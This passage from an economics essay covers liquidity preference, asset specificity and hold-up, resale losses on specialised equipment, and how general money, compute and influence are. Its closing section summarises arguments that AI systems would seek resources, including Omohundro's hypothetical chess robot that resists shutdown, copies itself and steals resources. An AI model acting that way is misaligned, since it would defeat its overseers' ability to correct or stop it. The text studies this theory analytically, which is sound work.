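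### Waiting for a good enough return

The manufacturer had only one chance to wait, but *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2014) extends Jones and Ostroy's account of money to an infinite horizon. In its model, a risk-neutral fund manager receives a fixed income each year and can invest only the cash already in hand. Each year the manager sees what a dollar invested now would return and decides how much to invest. The manager cannot undo an investment, and uninvested cash earns nothing.

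The best strategy is to invest all the available cash when the return is above a certain level, called the reservation value, and none when it is below. If returns are independent from year to year, the reservation value R solves

R = β × E[max(z, R)],

where z is next year's return and β is the weight the manager gives to next year. R is what a dollar of cash is worth to a manager who keeps it and waits.

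Let β be 0.95, and suppose that a dollar invested returns $1.00 or $1.20 with equal odds. The manager refuses the lower return and accepts the higher, so R = 0.95 × (½R + ½ × 1.20), which gives about $1.09. If the possible returns spread to $0.90 and $1.30, R rises to about $1.18. The manager would accept an unexpected chance to earn $1.10 in the first case but not in the second. A wider spread raises R because it improves the good returns, and the manager can still refuse the bad ones.

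Nishimura and Ozaki prove that a mean-preserving spread never lowers the reservation value in their model. This holds even when this year's return helps to predict next year's, as long as the relationship between the two meets certain regularity conditions. One is that a higher return this year must not make next year's prospects worse.

They conclude that more risk increases the demand for money, but Nishimura and Ozaki (2003), in *Liquidity Motives of Holding Money under Investment Risk*, had found that the effect was ambiguous without further conditions. In the example above, average cash holdings do not change, because the manager invests half the time both before and after the spread. They can also fall. If a dollar returns $1.00 four years in five and $1.50 one year in five, the reservation value is $1.19, and the manager invests one year in five. If the $1.00 then becomes an even chance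 of $0.60 or $1.40, the average return is unchanged but the reservation value rises to $1.32. The manager is choosier, but now invests three years in five, because $1.40 is also good enough. The average amount of cash in hand at the start of a year drops from 5 years' income to 1.7.

The 2014 paper also considers Knightian uncertainty, in which the manager does not know the odds. The manager considers a range of probabilities and judges each strategy by the least favourable one. Widening the range lowers the reservation value or leaves it unchanged. If the chance of a $1.20 return could be anything from 30% to 70%, the manager plans for 30%, and the reservation value falls from $1.09 to $1.02. The manager therefore invests more readily and tends to hold less cash.

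This seems to contradict Keynes, who expected people to want more money when they distrusted their forecasts, but the two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty. In Nishimura and Ozaki's model, the manager knows what today's investment will return and is unsure only about future opportunities, so investing now avoids that uncertainty. Keynes was thinking of investments whose returns people had to guess.

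Both effects can occur in the toy example. Suppose the manufacturer knows only that the chance of a bear year is between 30% and 70%, and judges each plan by its worst case. Buying either machine now has a worst-case average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Waiting still earns 8p, because the signal is equally accurate in bear years and car years. The accuracy above which waiting is better therefore falls from 75% to 55%. Now suppose the manufacturer trusts the even odds but knows only that the signal is right between 70% and 90% of the time. They will plan for 70% and buy a machine today.

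## Asset specificity: the risk of depending on one use or one partner

The fourth toy manufacturer in the opening example was worried about the only shop that stocks the toy. The manufacturer may know that the toy will sell, have a bank willing to lend, and expect no useful news by spring. But once the machine is in place, the shop can cut the price it pays, and the manufacturer will have to accept because nobody else wants what the machine makes.

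Economists call it hold-up when one side invests and its partner then uses bargaining power to take the quasi-rent. Quasi-rent is what an asset earns in its present use beyond what it could earn in its next best use.

### How many possible partners become one

An investment can tie its owner to one partner in several ways. Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, lists five kinds of specificity:

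- Site specificity comes from location, as with a workshop built next door to its only customer.
- Physical specificity comes from design, as with a die that stamps one distinctive shape.
- Human specificity comes from skills that are useful mainly to one employer.
- Dedicated assets are large investments that a supplier makes because it expects one customer to keep buying.
- Brand-name capital is the value of a reputation attached to one name.

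*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) adds a kind of asset specificity that depends on timing. A morning newspaper, for example, cannot wait a week for another printer.

Ordinary, general-purpose equipment can be a dedicated asset if a firm buys more of it than it could use without one particular customer. For example, a manufacturer might buy ten standard moulding machines to supply one chain of shops, and then find that the rest of the market has work for only three.

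At first, a shop that wants a toy made can usually take bids from many manufacturers. Once one of them has bought a special machine to make it, that manufacturer needs the shop, and the shop may not find another supplier quickly. Williamson calls this change the Fundamental Transformation. It can also happen without special equipment, because a supplier's workers may learn so much on the job that outsiders can no longer compete for the next contract.

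A complete contract would prevent hold-up, but Williamson thinks nobody can write one for a complicated transaction. People have bounded rationality, which means they try to act sensibly but cannot foresee everything, so their contracts have gaps. They can still expect the gaps to cause trouble. Williamson also assumes some opportunism. Most people do what they say most of the time, but one side may take advantage when something unexpected happens and a lot of money depends on it.

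Uncertainty matters here because it leaves gaps in contracts. If both sides could foresee every event and a court could easily check what had happened, even a highly specific asset would be fairly safe.

### Two machines and one buyer

Suppose a manufacturer can spend 100 on either of two machines. A specialized machine would earn 120 from one buyer but only 30 from anyone else. A general machine would earn 110 from any of several buyers. If that one buyer keeps its word, the specialized machine makes a profit of 20 and the general machine 10.

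The special machine has a quasi-rent of 120 − 30 = 90. Once the manufacturer has paid for it, the buyer can threaten to leave, and the manufacturer is better off accepting anything above 30. If the buyer takes half the quasi-rent, the machine brings in 120 − 45 = 75, a loss of 25. A manufacturer who expects this will buy the general machine.

The manufacturer does not need to be risk-averse or prudent to make this choice, and the example contains no random events. The choice can make sense even if the buyer can take only a small share of the quasi-rent. If that share is t, the special machine brings in 120 − 90t, which is less than 110 whenever t is more than one ninth.

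The manufacturer may also be unsure whether the buyer is honest. If the buyer will take half the quasi-rent with probability p, the special machine brings in 120 − 45p on average. A risk-neutral manufacturer should choose it only if p is below about 22%.

The buyer could try to solve the problem by paying 35 in advance. The manufacturer would then receive 35 + 75 = 110, as much as the general machine would earn, and the buyer would receive 45 later, for a net gain of 10. But the buyer would have to make sure that the manufacturer bought the special machine. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep the 35, buy the general machine and end up with 145.

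A partner cannot take the whole quasi-rent if someone else would pay enough to use the asset where it stands. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that a publisher hires for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, the first can push the price down only to about $3,500, taking $2,000 of the quasi-rent. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose all $3,000.

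The owner would lose just as much by moving the press in either case, but is safer with two possible customers. A second customer reduces the risk of depending on one partner, but does not reduce the separate risk of depending on one use.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing a breakdown and asking for more money. Even a short delay would badly hurt a newspaper, whereas a book publisher can plan well ahead and send a book to a printer anywhere in the country. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not.

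Fear of hold-up raises costs even if nobody attempts it. A publisher may keep a spare press or extra stock that it would not otherwise need, and owners may choose less specific equipment to avoid being "locked in".

### Staying general or gaining control

A firm can respond to the risk of hold-up by buying a general-purpose machine, or by buying a special-purpose one and getting protection against that risk. Williamson's contracting schema starts from this choice between general-purpose and special-purpose technology.

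A manufacturer using the general-purpose technology can rely on ordinary competition, since an unhappy buyer or seller can go elsewhere. A manufacturer using the special-purpose technology without protection will demand a higher price if it sees the danger. The two sides can reduce the danger with safeguards such as penalties for leaving early, access to each other's records, or an agreed arbitrator. If these are not enough, one side can buy the other. Williamson treats common ownership as a last resort because large organisations have bureaucratic costs and weaker incentives.

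Suppose that contractual safeguards cost 4 and prevent hold-up completely, and that running the manufacturer and buyer as one firm costs an extra 8.

| Arrangement | Profit after all costs |
|---|---|
| General machine | 10 |
| Special machine, no safeguards | −25 |
| Special machine, contract with safeguards | 16 |
| Special machine, one firm owns both sides | 12 |

The contract is the best choice if it is reliable. If it fails one time in five and the buyer takes 45 when it does, its average profit drops from 16 to 7, and common ownership becomes the best choice. If common ownership cost 11 instead of 8, the manufacturer would go back to the general machine. Doubts about a contract can lead a firm to choose a general-purpose resource or to seek more control over a specific one, depending on what control costs.

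Williamson points out that buyers have their own reason to offer safeguards, because a supplier who feels safe will quote a lower price. Lenders similarly finance vehicles or a city office building on simple terms, because they can recover much of their money from these assets if the borrower fails. A firm that wants special-purpose equipment can either make it less specialised to get a cheaper loan, or sell shares and give the shareholders a board of directors to oversee the managers.

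Reputation can protect an investment too. Klein and colleagues argue that a partner will behave well if the future profits from the relationship are worth more than the gain from cheating once. In the two-machine example, the buyer can gain 45 by cheating. At an interest rate of 10%, the relationship is worth more than that if it brings the buyer more than 4.5 a year forever. This safeguard is much weaker when the future is uncertain. If there is a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end for some other reason, it has to bring in more than about 16.9 a year.

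Making an asset more specific can sometimes be a safeguard. The ice-cream company Tastee-Freez required its franchisees to buy nearly all the equipment they needed, but rented them one patented part for a dollar a month. Without that part, the equipment had little resale value. Klein and colleagues believe the company did this deliberately. A franchisee who let quality slip could lose the franchise and much of the investment, so the company had more reason to trust its franchisees. One disadvantage of general-purpose resources is that an owner who can leave without losing anything may find it harder to win a partner's trust.

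### What ownership can and cannot fix

Ownership does not remove every risk of hold-up. A firm that buys a machine does not own the mechanic who alone knows how to keep it running, and the mechanic can still demand more money. (An AI system that relied on one developer for maintenance would face a similar problem.)

A large firm also cannot simply buy its suppliers and let them carry on as before. Williamson considers a buyer that promises to intervene in a newly acquired supplier only when doing so would help both, while the supplier's managers promise to look after the equipment. Neither promise is self-enforcing, because the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits away from the supplier, and managers who no longer own the equipment may neglect it. If such promises were always kept, Williamson argues, combining firms would always be profitable, and the whole economy would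 end up as one company.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the property-rights theory, a mathematical theory of ownership, in papers published in 1986 and 1990. In it, the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership determines what each side can do if negotiations fail, which affects how much each can demand and therefore how much each will invest beforehand. If the buyer owned the machine, the buyer could safely invest in advertising the toy, but the manufacturer would have less reason to invest in learning to make it well. It is often better for the asset to belong to the side whose investment matters more.

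The two-machine example fits this theory because the loss occurs when the manufacturer chooses a machine that earns 10 less, and the buyer's demands waste nothing once the machine is in place. Williamson objects to the theory's assumptions that both sides know what everything is worth and can bargain at no cost. He argues that much of the damage comes from disputes, delays and failures to adapt during the contract.

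### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The best-known example of hold-up is also one of the most disputed. As Klein and colleagues tell it, car makers around 1919 were switching from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required special stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher Body. The promise protected Fisher's investment in the machines, since General Motors could not threaten to buy elsewhere.

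It also gave Fisher an opportunity to overcharge, so the contract set the price at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. Fisher could not charge General Motors more than it charged other customers for similar bodies, or more than the market average, and an arbitrator would settle price disputes.

Demand then grew much faster than either company had expected, and by 1924 more than 65% of the cars General Motors produced had closed bodies. Fisher was making many more bodies for each dollar of equipment, but the price did not reflect this saving, because the contract set it at Fisher's costs, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. General Motors thought the price was too high. It also complained that Fisher would not build plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, which would have tied Fisher more closely to one customer. In this account, the clause that protected Fisher from hold-up had exposed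 General Motors to it. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926.

Benjamin Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described the hold-up analysis as an extension of Ronald Coase's 1937 essay on why firms exist. After studying the history of General Motors and Fisher Body, Coase concluded in 2000 that no hold-up had taken place, and noted that Fisher had been building plants near those of General Motors. Other critics argued that General Motors bought Fisher Body for better coordination and the services of the Fisher brothers. Klein was still defending his account in 2008.

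Two details in the original account also call for caution. General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, although Klein and colleagues believe the Fisher brothers kept control. The evidence that General Motors was unhappy about the price comes from its long-time head, Alfred Sloan, who testified in an antitrust case in the early 1950s, more than 25 years after the merger.

Researchers have tested Williamson's theory on many other transactions. Williamson reports more than 800 tests by 2006 and says the results broadly support the theory, citing surveys by Macher and Richman and by Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar. Many of these studies test whether firms are more likely to make a part themselves when it requires specific assets.

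That is good evidence that firms use ownership to manage specificity, but weaker evidence that they choose general assets out of fear, because a manufacturer who avoided the special machine would appear in such a study as an ordinary firm trading in a market. Klein and colleagues also note that firms partly choose how specific their assets are, with the cost of contracting in mind. A study that treats specificity as a fixed feature of the technology can therefore produce a wrong estimate of its effect on ownership.

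### What specialised equipment sells for

The cost of depending on one use is easier to measure than that of depending on one partner. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied equipment from three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down after the Cold War. Using the original and resale prices of 127 lots from one plant, they estimated that the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for inflation and age.

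They also estimated what a buyer would get by reselling equipment immediately. A machine tool bought for $100,000 would fetch about $38,000. At the same price, a forklift, which many industries can use, would fetch about $59,000. A profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts sections of wings and fuselages, would fetch only about $17,000. The sample included only six lots of forklifts and seven of profilers, so the forklift figure in particular is rough.

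Equipment often loses value because a new owner has no use for its most expensive features. One aerospace company's wind tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles an hour. Its new owner rented it to customers such as architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only gentle winds. In the sample of 127 lots, other aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment.

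Finding those buyers took time. A company with plenty of cash spent four months selling one plant's equipment privately before holding an auction, and aerospace firms bought 32% of the equipment by value. A company with heavy debts auctioned everything from another plant, and aerospace firms bought less than 5%. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to the companies' patience, since the plants seemed to have similar equipment. Two plants are not much evidence, but the comparison suggests that a cash reserve can make specific assets less risky to own, because the owner can wait for a better offer.

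The aerospace industry was shrinking, so even the most suitable buyers had little need for more equipment. Resale losses may be smaller in better times. Todd Pulvino ran a similar analysis for Ramey and Shapiro on 391 sales of used aircraft, mostly from a period when airlines were growing. He estimated a loss on immediate resale of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. An airliner has few uses besides flying, but many airlines can fly it. On the other hand, an auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was unusually easy to sell to other industries, rating it 10 out of 10, against 2 for steel.

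Some firms pay in advance to avoid these losses. Ramey and Shapiro learned at a car assembly plant that the company had paid 10% to 15% more for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure.

In Kermani and Ma's bankruptcy data, custom design lowers resale values the most. Their estimates imply that removing all custom design would raise the average recovery rate for plant and equipment by 58 percentage points. Removing transport costs would raise it by 12 points, and removing wear by 11. Business conditions matter less than the aerospace example might suggest. When an industry's growth is 10 points higher, recovery rates rise by about 1.5 points.

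A whole firm can be a specific asset too. Even in the bankruptcy sample, the median firm was worth about twice as much in operation as its assets would fetch separately. Part of this gap arises because the firm's people and equipment work well together, a benefit that a buyer of the separate machines would not get.

### When uncertainty rises

If resale losses make firms cautious, firms with specific assets should cut investment more when the future becomes less certain. Kim and Kung (2013), in *Asset Redeployability, Economic Uncertainty, and Corporate Investment*, tested this using four shocks: the 1990 Gulf crisis, the Russian default of 1998, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They used government data to score 180 types of asset by the share of 123 industries that used each one. Truck trailers scored 0.65 and oil and gas wells 0.02. They then gave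 each industry an average score based on the assets it bought.

After a shock, firms in industries with lower scores cut investment more. Where scores were one standard deviation lower, quarterly investment fell by an additional 0.13% of total assets, a substantial difference given that the median firm invested 0.9% of its assets each quarter. The published version, *The Asset Redeployability Channel* (Kim and Kung, 2017), also accounts for how easily firms in the same industry can use an asset, and reaches the same conclusion.

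Counting the industries that use an asset is an imperfect way to measure how easily its owner can resell it. Kermani and Ma note that only a few industries use ships and aircraft, though these are mobile and durable, while many use computers, though these soon lose their value. The count also depends on how finely the government divides its categories. In Kermani and Ma's data, Kim and Kung's measure does not seem to explain recovery rates, and industries that score high on it tend to own less plant and equipment, which may affect the results. Kermani and Ma's own measure avoids these problems and matches each kind of asset to its own resale value. Using it, they also find that low resale values are linked to caution under uncertainty. The recovery rate for equipment affects how uncertainty changes investment in equipment but not in inventory, and the reverse is true for the recovery rate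 for inventory.

Kim and Kung also found that firms with less redeployable assets increased their investment more quickly once the uncertainty faded. This suggests that these firms had been waiting for news, the motive discussed in the last section, but it is not evidence that they feared a particular partner.

Firms that buy fewer specific assets when the future is uncertain do not necessarily sell the ones they already have. In Kermani and Ma's data, firms in industries with lower resale values were less likely to sell equipment in a given year. Campello, Kankanhalli and Kim (2021), in *Delayed Creative Destruction*, found that uncertainty made shipping companies slower both to buy new ships and to dispose of old ones. They saw the same pattern when attacks by Somali pirates increased between 2009 and 2011. While the companies put off new commitments, they also kept money tied up in old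 ships they might otherwise have sold or scrapped.

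## How general are money, compute and influence?

The toy manufacturers kept cash because it could pay for a machine, the rent or whatever they decided they needed after the spring toy fair. Writers on AI often list compute and influence alongside money as things that would help an agent with almost any goal. But a resource can be general in one respect and specific in another, so the table compares the three on six properties.

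| Property | Money | Compute | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Nearly anything for sale | Any task a computer can do | Depends on who has to do what |
| Cost and speed of conversion | Seconds, for a small fee | Days to months, at an uncertain price | Slow bargaining, often with no price |
| Durability | Falls with inflation | Chips age, and unused hours are lost | Offices end, and reputations can collapse |
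| Market depth | Very deep for major currencies | Patchy, with many private contracts | No open market for most kinds |
| Need for other people's acceptance | High, but usually met | Moderate: power, networks, software | Total |
| Risk of blocking or confiscation | Banks and governments can freeze it | Governments and landlords can cut off access | People can stop cooperating |

### Money, and what happens when everybody wants it

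Someone who holds a major currency does not need to decide in advance what to buy, and sellers rarely ask how the buyer earned the money. Money serves a few goals badly, and Levinstein and Rushing give the example of becoming a Catholic monk. Inflation reduces what money can buy, but not its power to settle debts. Hayes quotes the economist Hyman Minsky, who thought money had a fixed value only against payments fixed in money. A tenant who has saved $2,000 can still pay a $2,000 rent bill after a year of high inflation, but may not be able to buy as much food.

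Money in a bank is useful only while banks and governments let payments through. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, which Russia still owned but could not spend.

Keynes noticed a different limit, which affects assets that people treat as nearly the same as money. Every sale of shares needs a buyer, so investors as a group cannot get out, even though each one thinks of their shares as liquid because they can sell them in a minute. The community can turn the factories behind the shares into something else only slowly, by using them to make goods. Hayes adds that a share's price can hold up despite many doubters as long as enough other people keep bidding, but it may fall when the usual bidders want to sell too.

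Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1992 why this problem is worse for specialised assets. The people who can best use such an asset are usually in the same business as the seller, so they tend to be short of money at the same time. Suppose an airliner is worth $50 million to another airline but only $30 million to an outside investor, who would have to find someone to fly it. If one badly run airline fails, its rivals will bid the price up towards $50 million. If a recession hits every airline, none of them can pay, and the investor gets the plane for about $30 million. Economists call this a fire sale. It can spread, because lenders who see the low price may decide that other airlines' planes are poor security for their loans.

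A rival that still had cash could buy the plane for slightly more than $30 million and gain nearly $20 million. A reserve is therefore worth most when other people have none. If every airline kept one, the price would not fall so far and the bargain would disappear.

Even government bonds can run short of buyers. Frightened investors normally buy US Treasury bonds, but in March 2020 many sold them because they wanted cash. Between 9 and 18 March the interest rate on ten-year Treasuries rose from 0.54% to 1.18%. A ten-year bond paying 0.54% a year would have lost about 6% of its price, more than all the interest it would ever pay. By early April the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries with newly created money.

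Cash stayed liquid throughout, but the public could not collectively turn its bonds into cash until the central bank supplied more. In this sense, liquidity can disappear when everyone wants it at once. Treasuries are close to money partly because the central bank can create money and is willing to buy them in an emergency.

### Compute: a useful resource that is hard to store

Nobody can create compute that quickly. Most of the compute used for AI comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a rush for them in early 2026. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps match buyers with sellers, so it sees prices that they seldom publish.

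The hourly price of a one-year rental of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A company with $1 million for a year's computing could have rented 67 of these chips in October and 48 in March, if they were available. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis approached for as few as 64 H100s, or the similar H200s, had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Companies renting chips short-term would not give them up, even at the higher prices.

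The argument for staying flexible by holding money depended on the manufacturer being sure of finding a machine for sale after the toy fair. An agent that expects to need compute, and fears a shortage, may do better to commit early.

Compute has many uses. The owner of a GPU can train a model, run one for customers, simulate the weather, or rent the chip out. But hardware that is good for one kind of work may be mediocre at another. According to SemiAnalysis, many of the largest models run best on the newest systems, which closely link 72 chips. The older H100s could still offer the best value for training, so demand for them stayed high.

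It takes some effort to find out what compute is worth. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes quotes scattered across large cloud companies, smaller specialists, marketplaces and brokers. Prices for the same chip vary widely. On lists that IntuitionLabs (2026) checked in October, Amazon charged $6.88 an hour for an H100 on demand in Virginia and $5.97 in a prepaid block, while two smaller companies charged $3.99. The products differ somewhat, since customers also pay for reliability, support and the freedom to leave. Still, Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found the largest clouds listing the same GPU at three to six times the lowest price from a specialist.

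Prices also change quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that the rent for a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Chips can also be unavailable at the posted price. SemiAnalysis explains that companies that rent out chips on demand usually keep their prices fixed for long periods and run out.

Money and compute differ most in how an owner can store them. A dollar left unspent today is available tomorrow, but an unused hour of GPU time is gone. To hold compute in reserve, an agent has to keep chips idle or pay for the right to use them. At the March price, keeping 64 H100s idle for a year would cost $1.3 million, while the same amount left in a bank would still be there at the end of the year. The agent could reduce the cost by renting them out, as some customers did with spare chips in early 2026, but then it would have to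 get them back when it needed them.

Chips lose value as better ones appear, though not always predictably. H100 rents held up, although most observers in late 2025 expected them to fall steeply and financial analysts criticised companies that spread the cost of their GPUs over six years. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted rent in Sarı's oldest group of GPUs fell 40%, from $1.77 an hour to $1.06, while for chips released from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

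For the newest group it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but part of the increase comes from better chips joining the list, because two of the four chips in the group were not yet on sale in October 2024. GPUs have been a decent store of value during a shortage. They have not yet been through a long glut with this much hardware in place, and an owner who needed to sell in one would be competing with many other sellers.

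Large clusters are more specific assets than the chips inside them. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year deals in which an AI company rents 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity and has a say in the storage and networking. Fifty megawatts supports about 24,000 of the newer chips, at roughly two kilowatts each. The owner could move the chips but would need another site with that much spare electricity and cooling. A data centre built for a single AI company is a dedicated asset in Williamson's sense, so its owner has the usual reason to want safeguards, and some customers now pay more than 20% in advance.

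People can use chips from far away because data is easy to send. For several years, this let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

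The rule changed who could use the chips without permission, and therefore how general the same chips were for a particular customer. It also left data-centre owners with fewer customers they could rent to if the original one left. Compute is easier to control in this way than physical cash because it sits in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, though bank money is nearly as easy to control.

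### Influence: power over whom, and to do what?

Influence is harder to put in a table because it is a relation between people, not an object. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, uses "power" and "influence" interchangeably for situations in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. So we can't say how much influence A has without specifying who B is and what A wants B to do. Baldwin compares a state that fails to get its way despite impressive resources to a player who holds a great bridge hand in a game of poker.

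Political scientists call a resource fungible if its owner can easily use it for a different purpose. Baldwin argues that political resources are much less fungible than economic ones. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot easily exchange that ability for leadership of the world's poorer countries. Politics has no equivalent of money that people could use to price one resource and buy another.

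Some resources are useful in more situations than others. Baldwin expects money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats or promises to be among the most widely useful, and hula hoops and two-headed goats among the least. Even a widely useful resource can be a liability in the wrong situation. In Baldwin's example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear weapons would be certain to lose. Money can also backfire, for example when someone offers it to a judge who has already decided to rule in their favor.

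Money works as a common scale in economics because people use it to trade one thing for another. Many scholars have hoped that power could play the same role in politics, and Baldwin's *Money and Power* quotes the popular remark that power is to political scientists what money is to the economist. Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, thinks this is hopeless as a way of measuring power. If politicians have no such currency, a scholar cannot create one by inventing an index.

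Kenneth Waltz, whose theory of international politics depends on ranking states by their overall capabilities, granted in 1986 that power is less fungible than money. But he thought this mattered mainly to weak states, because strong ones have many kinds of capability and can find one to suit most occasions. In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, Art (1996) defended the usefulness of military force, arguing that it can affect matters unrelated to fighting because its effects spill over and because governments link issues. For example, a country that relies on a stronger ally for protection may give way to it in a trade dispute.

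Baldwin (1999), in *Force, fungibility, and influence*, replied that this confuses how much power a state has with how fungible that power is. A rich person can buy more than a poor one, but a dollar buys the same amount for both. Baldwin is right about what "fungible" means, but Waltz's point still matters to anyone worried about a very powerful actor, since someone with enough different kinds of influence can affect most outcomes even if each kind works in only one area. Gaining general influence this way requires acquiring many separate kinds of it, whereas someone who wants to be ready for anything can just accumulate more money.

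Four common kinds show how different the exchange can be.

**Office** gives its holder legal control over budgets, appointments and rules. A minister can trade support for one bill against support for another, but selling a decision for cash is usually a crime. The power stays with the post when the holder leaves. Levinstein and Rushing call the American president the most powerful person in the world, in the sense of controlling resources that matter to humanity, but add that the job would get in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Many people would refuse the presidency, though most would accept an easy $10 million.

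**Reputation** brings credit, customers and the benefit of the doubt. It is probably the closest of the four to a general-purpose resource, because it helps in dealings with strangers. But its owner cannot transfer it, and exploiting it can destroy it, since a buyer who cheats one supplier may lose the trust of the next. A reputation for keeping promises is also useful for different purposes than a reputation for carrying out threats.

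**Alliances** provide help in circumstances that the partners have roughly agreed on. An ally who would defend a country's border may still oppose that country over fishing rights. Like the bank's promise to lend, an alliance is useful only if the partner is willing and able to deliver in a bad year. If the same crisis threatens every member, each may need its soldiers at home.

**Coercive capacity** is the ability to hurt people or stop them from doing something. Its owner can exchange it for obedience, and sometimes for money, as protection rackets do. It is a poor way to get goodwill or careful work. Guzzini notes that military resources may be of little use against friends, and that the most powerful police force is one that does not need to shoot. An authority that people accept as legitimate can achieve a lot with few resources, while constant use of force makes each threat less effective.

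People can also have too much influence for their own good. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, treats power as a means that may or may not be useful, and thinks states run risks with too much of it as well as too little. A weak state may invite attack, while a very strong one may frighten its neighbours into arming themselves and joining forces. Large holdings of money can attract thieves and tax collectors, but an extra $1,000 in savings does not normally lead others to unite against the saver.

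### What carries over from money

Compute has much of money's usefulness to an agent that does not yet know what it will want. It can do many kinds of work, different owners can use it, and when supply is short an owner can rent it out for cash. But compute cannot be saved for later the way money can, so someone who keeps a small reserve against unknown expenses will nearly always prefer money. Fear of a compute shortage is a reason to hold compute, much as fear of a drought is a reason to store water.

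Influence is less like money. It can be very valuable in an emergency, when nothing else will make people cooperate, but most kinds have no unit of measurement and no market, and many are lost when transferred. An agent has to know roughly whom it will need to influence, and about what, before it can tell which kind to build up.

Some exchanges between the three are also easier than others. Money can buy compute when any is for sale, and compute can earn money. Money can pay for advertising, lobbying or an army, but people still decide whether to be persuaded or to fight. Turning influence back into money is often illegal, and the owner may lose the trust that made the influence valuable.

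Money, compute and influence all depend on other people, and a crisis can make all three harder to use. Only money has an issuer that can create another trillion dollars in a few weeks. Adding compute takes longer because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, and a government that has lost the public's trust cannot restore it by issuing more.

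## The arguments that AI systems would seek general-purpose resources

The first arguments that AI systems would seek resources were about resources more basic than money, compute and influence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and a system that does not already care about people has no reason to avoid hurting them to get more.

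### Goals that take matter and energy

Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

The argument assumes that the robot is consistent in choosing means to its goal. Omohundro thinks capable systems will become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep buying plane tickets and end up back where they started. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would end up maximising expected utility. Tarsney also studies agents that maximise expected utility, but doubts that such arguments show that advanced AI systems must do so.

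Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, such as computing more digits of π. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the argument about resources is that such a system could turn matter and energy into more hardware, backups and protection, which would serve almost any goal.

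Neither argument requires the AI system to be uncertain about anything; only the people predicting its behaviour are uncertain. The chess robot would seek more energy because playing more chess takes more energy, just as a baker with orders for 500 loaves buys enough flour for 500.

The resources are general because every physical process uses them, but they are not equally useful to every agent. A chess robot without a smelter, for example, can do little with iron ore. A raw material is a general-purpose resource only for an agent that can easily turn it into other things.

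Some goals also require very few resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. Even when more resources would help, getting them may not be worthwhile. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but does not try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

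### Taking resources from one place to use in another

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent one pool of resources. At each step, the agent decides what to send to each region and what to do there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or produce new ones, which go into the pool. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

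A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces some extra. Suppose an agent does not care what happens in a region, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every best plan then extracts resources from that region, because the agent could improve any plan that leaves the region alone by adding the cheap lunch and using the extra resources elsewhere. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

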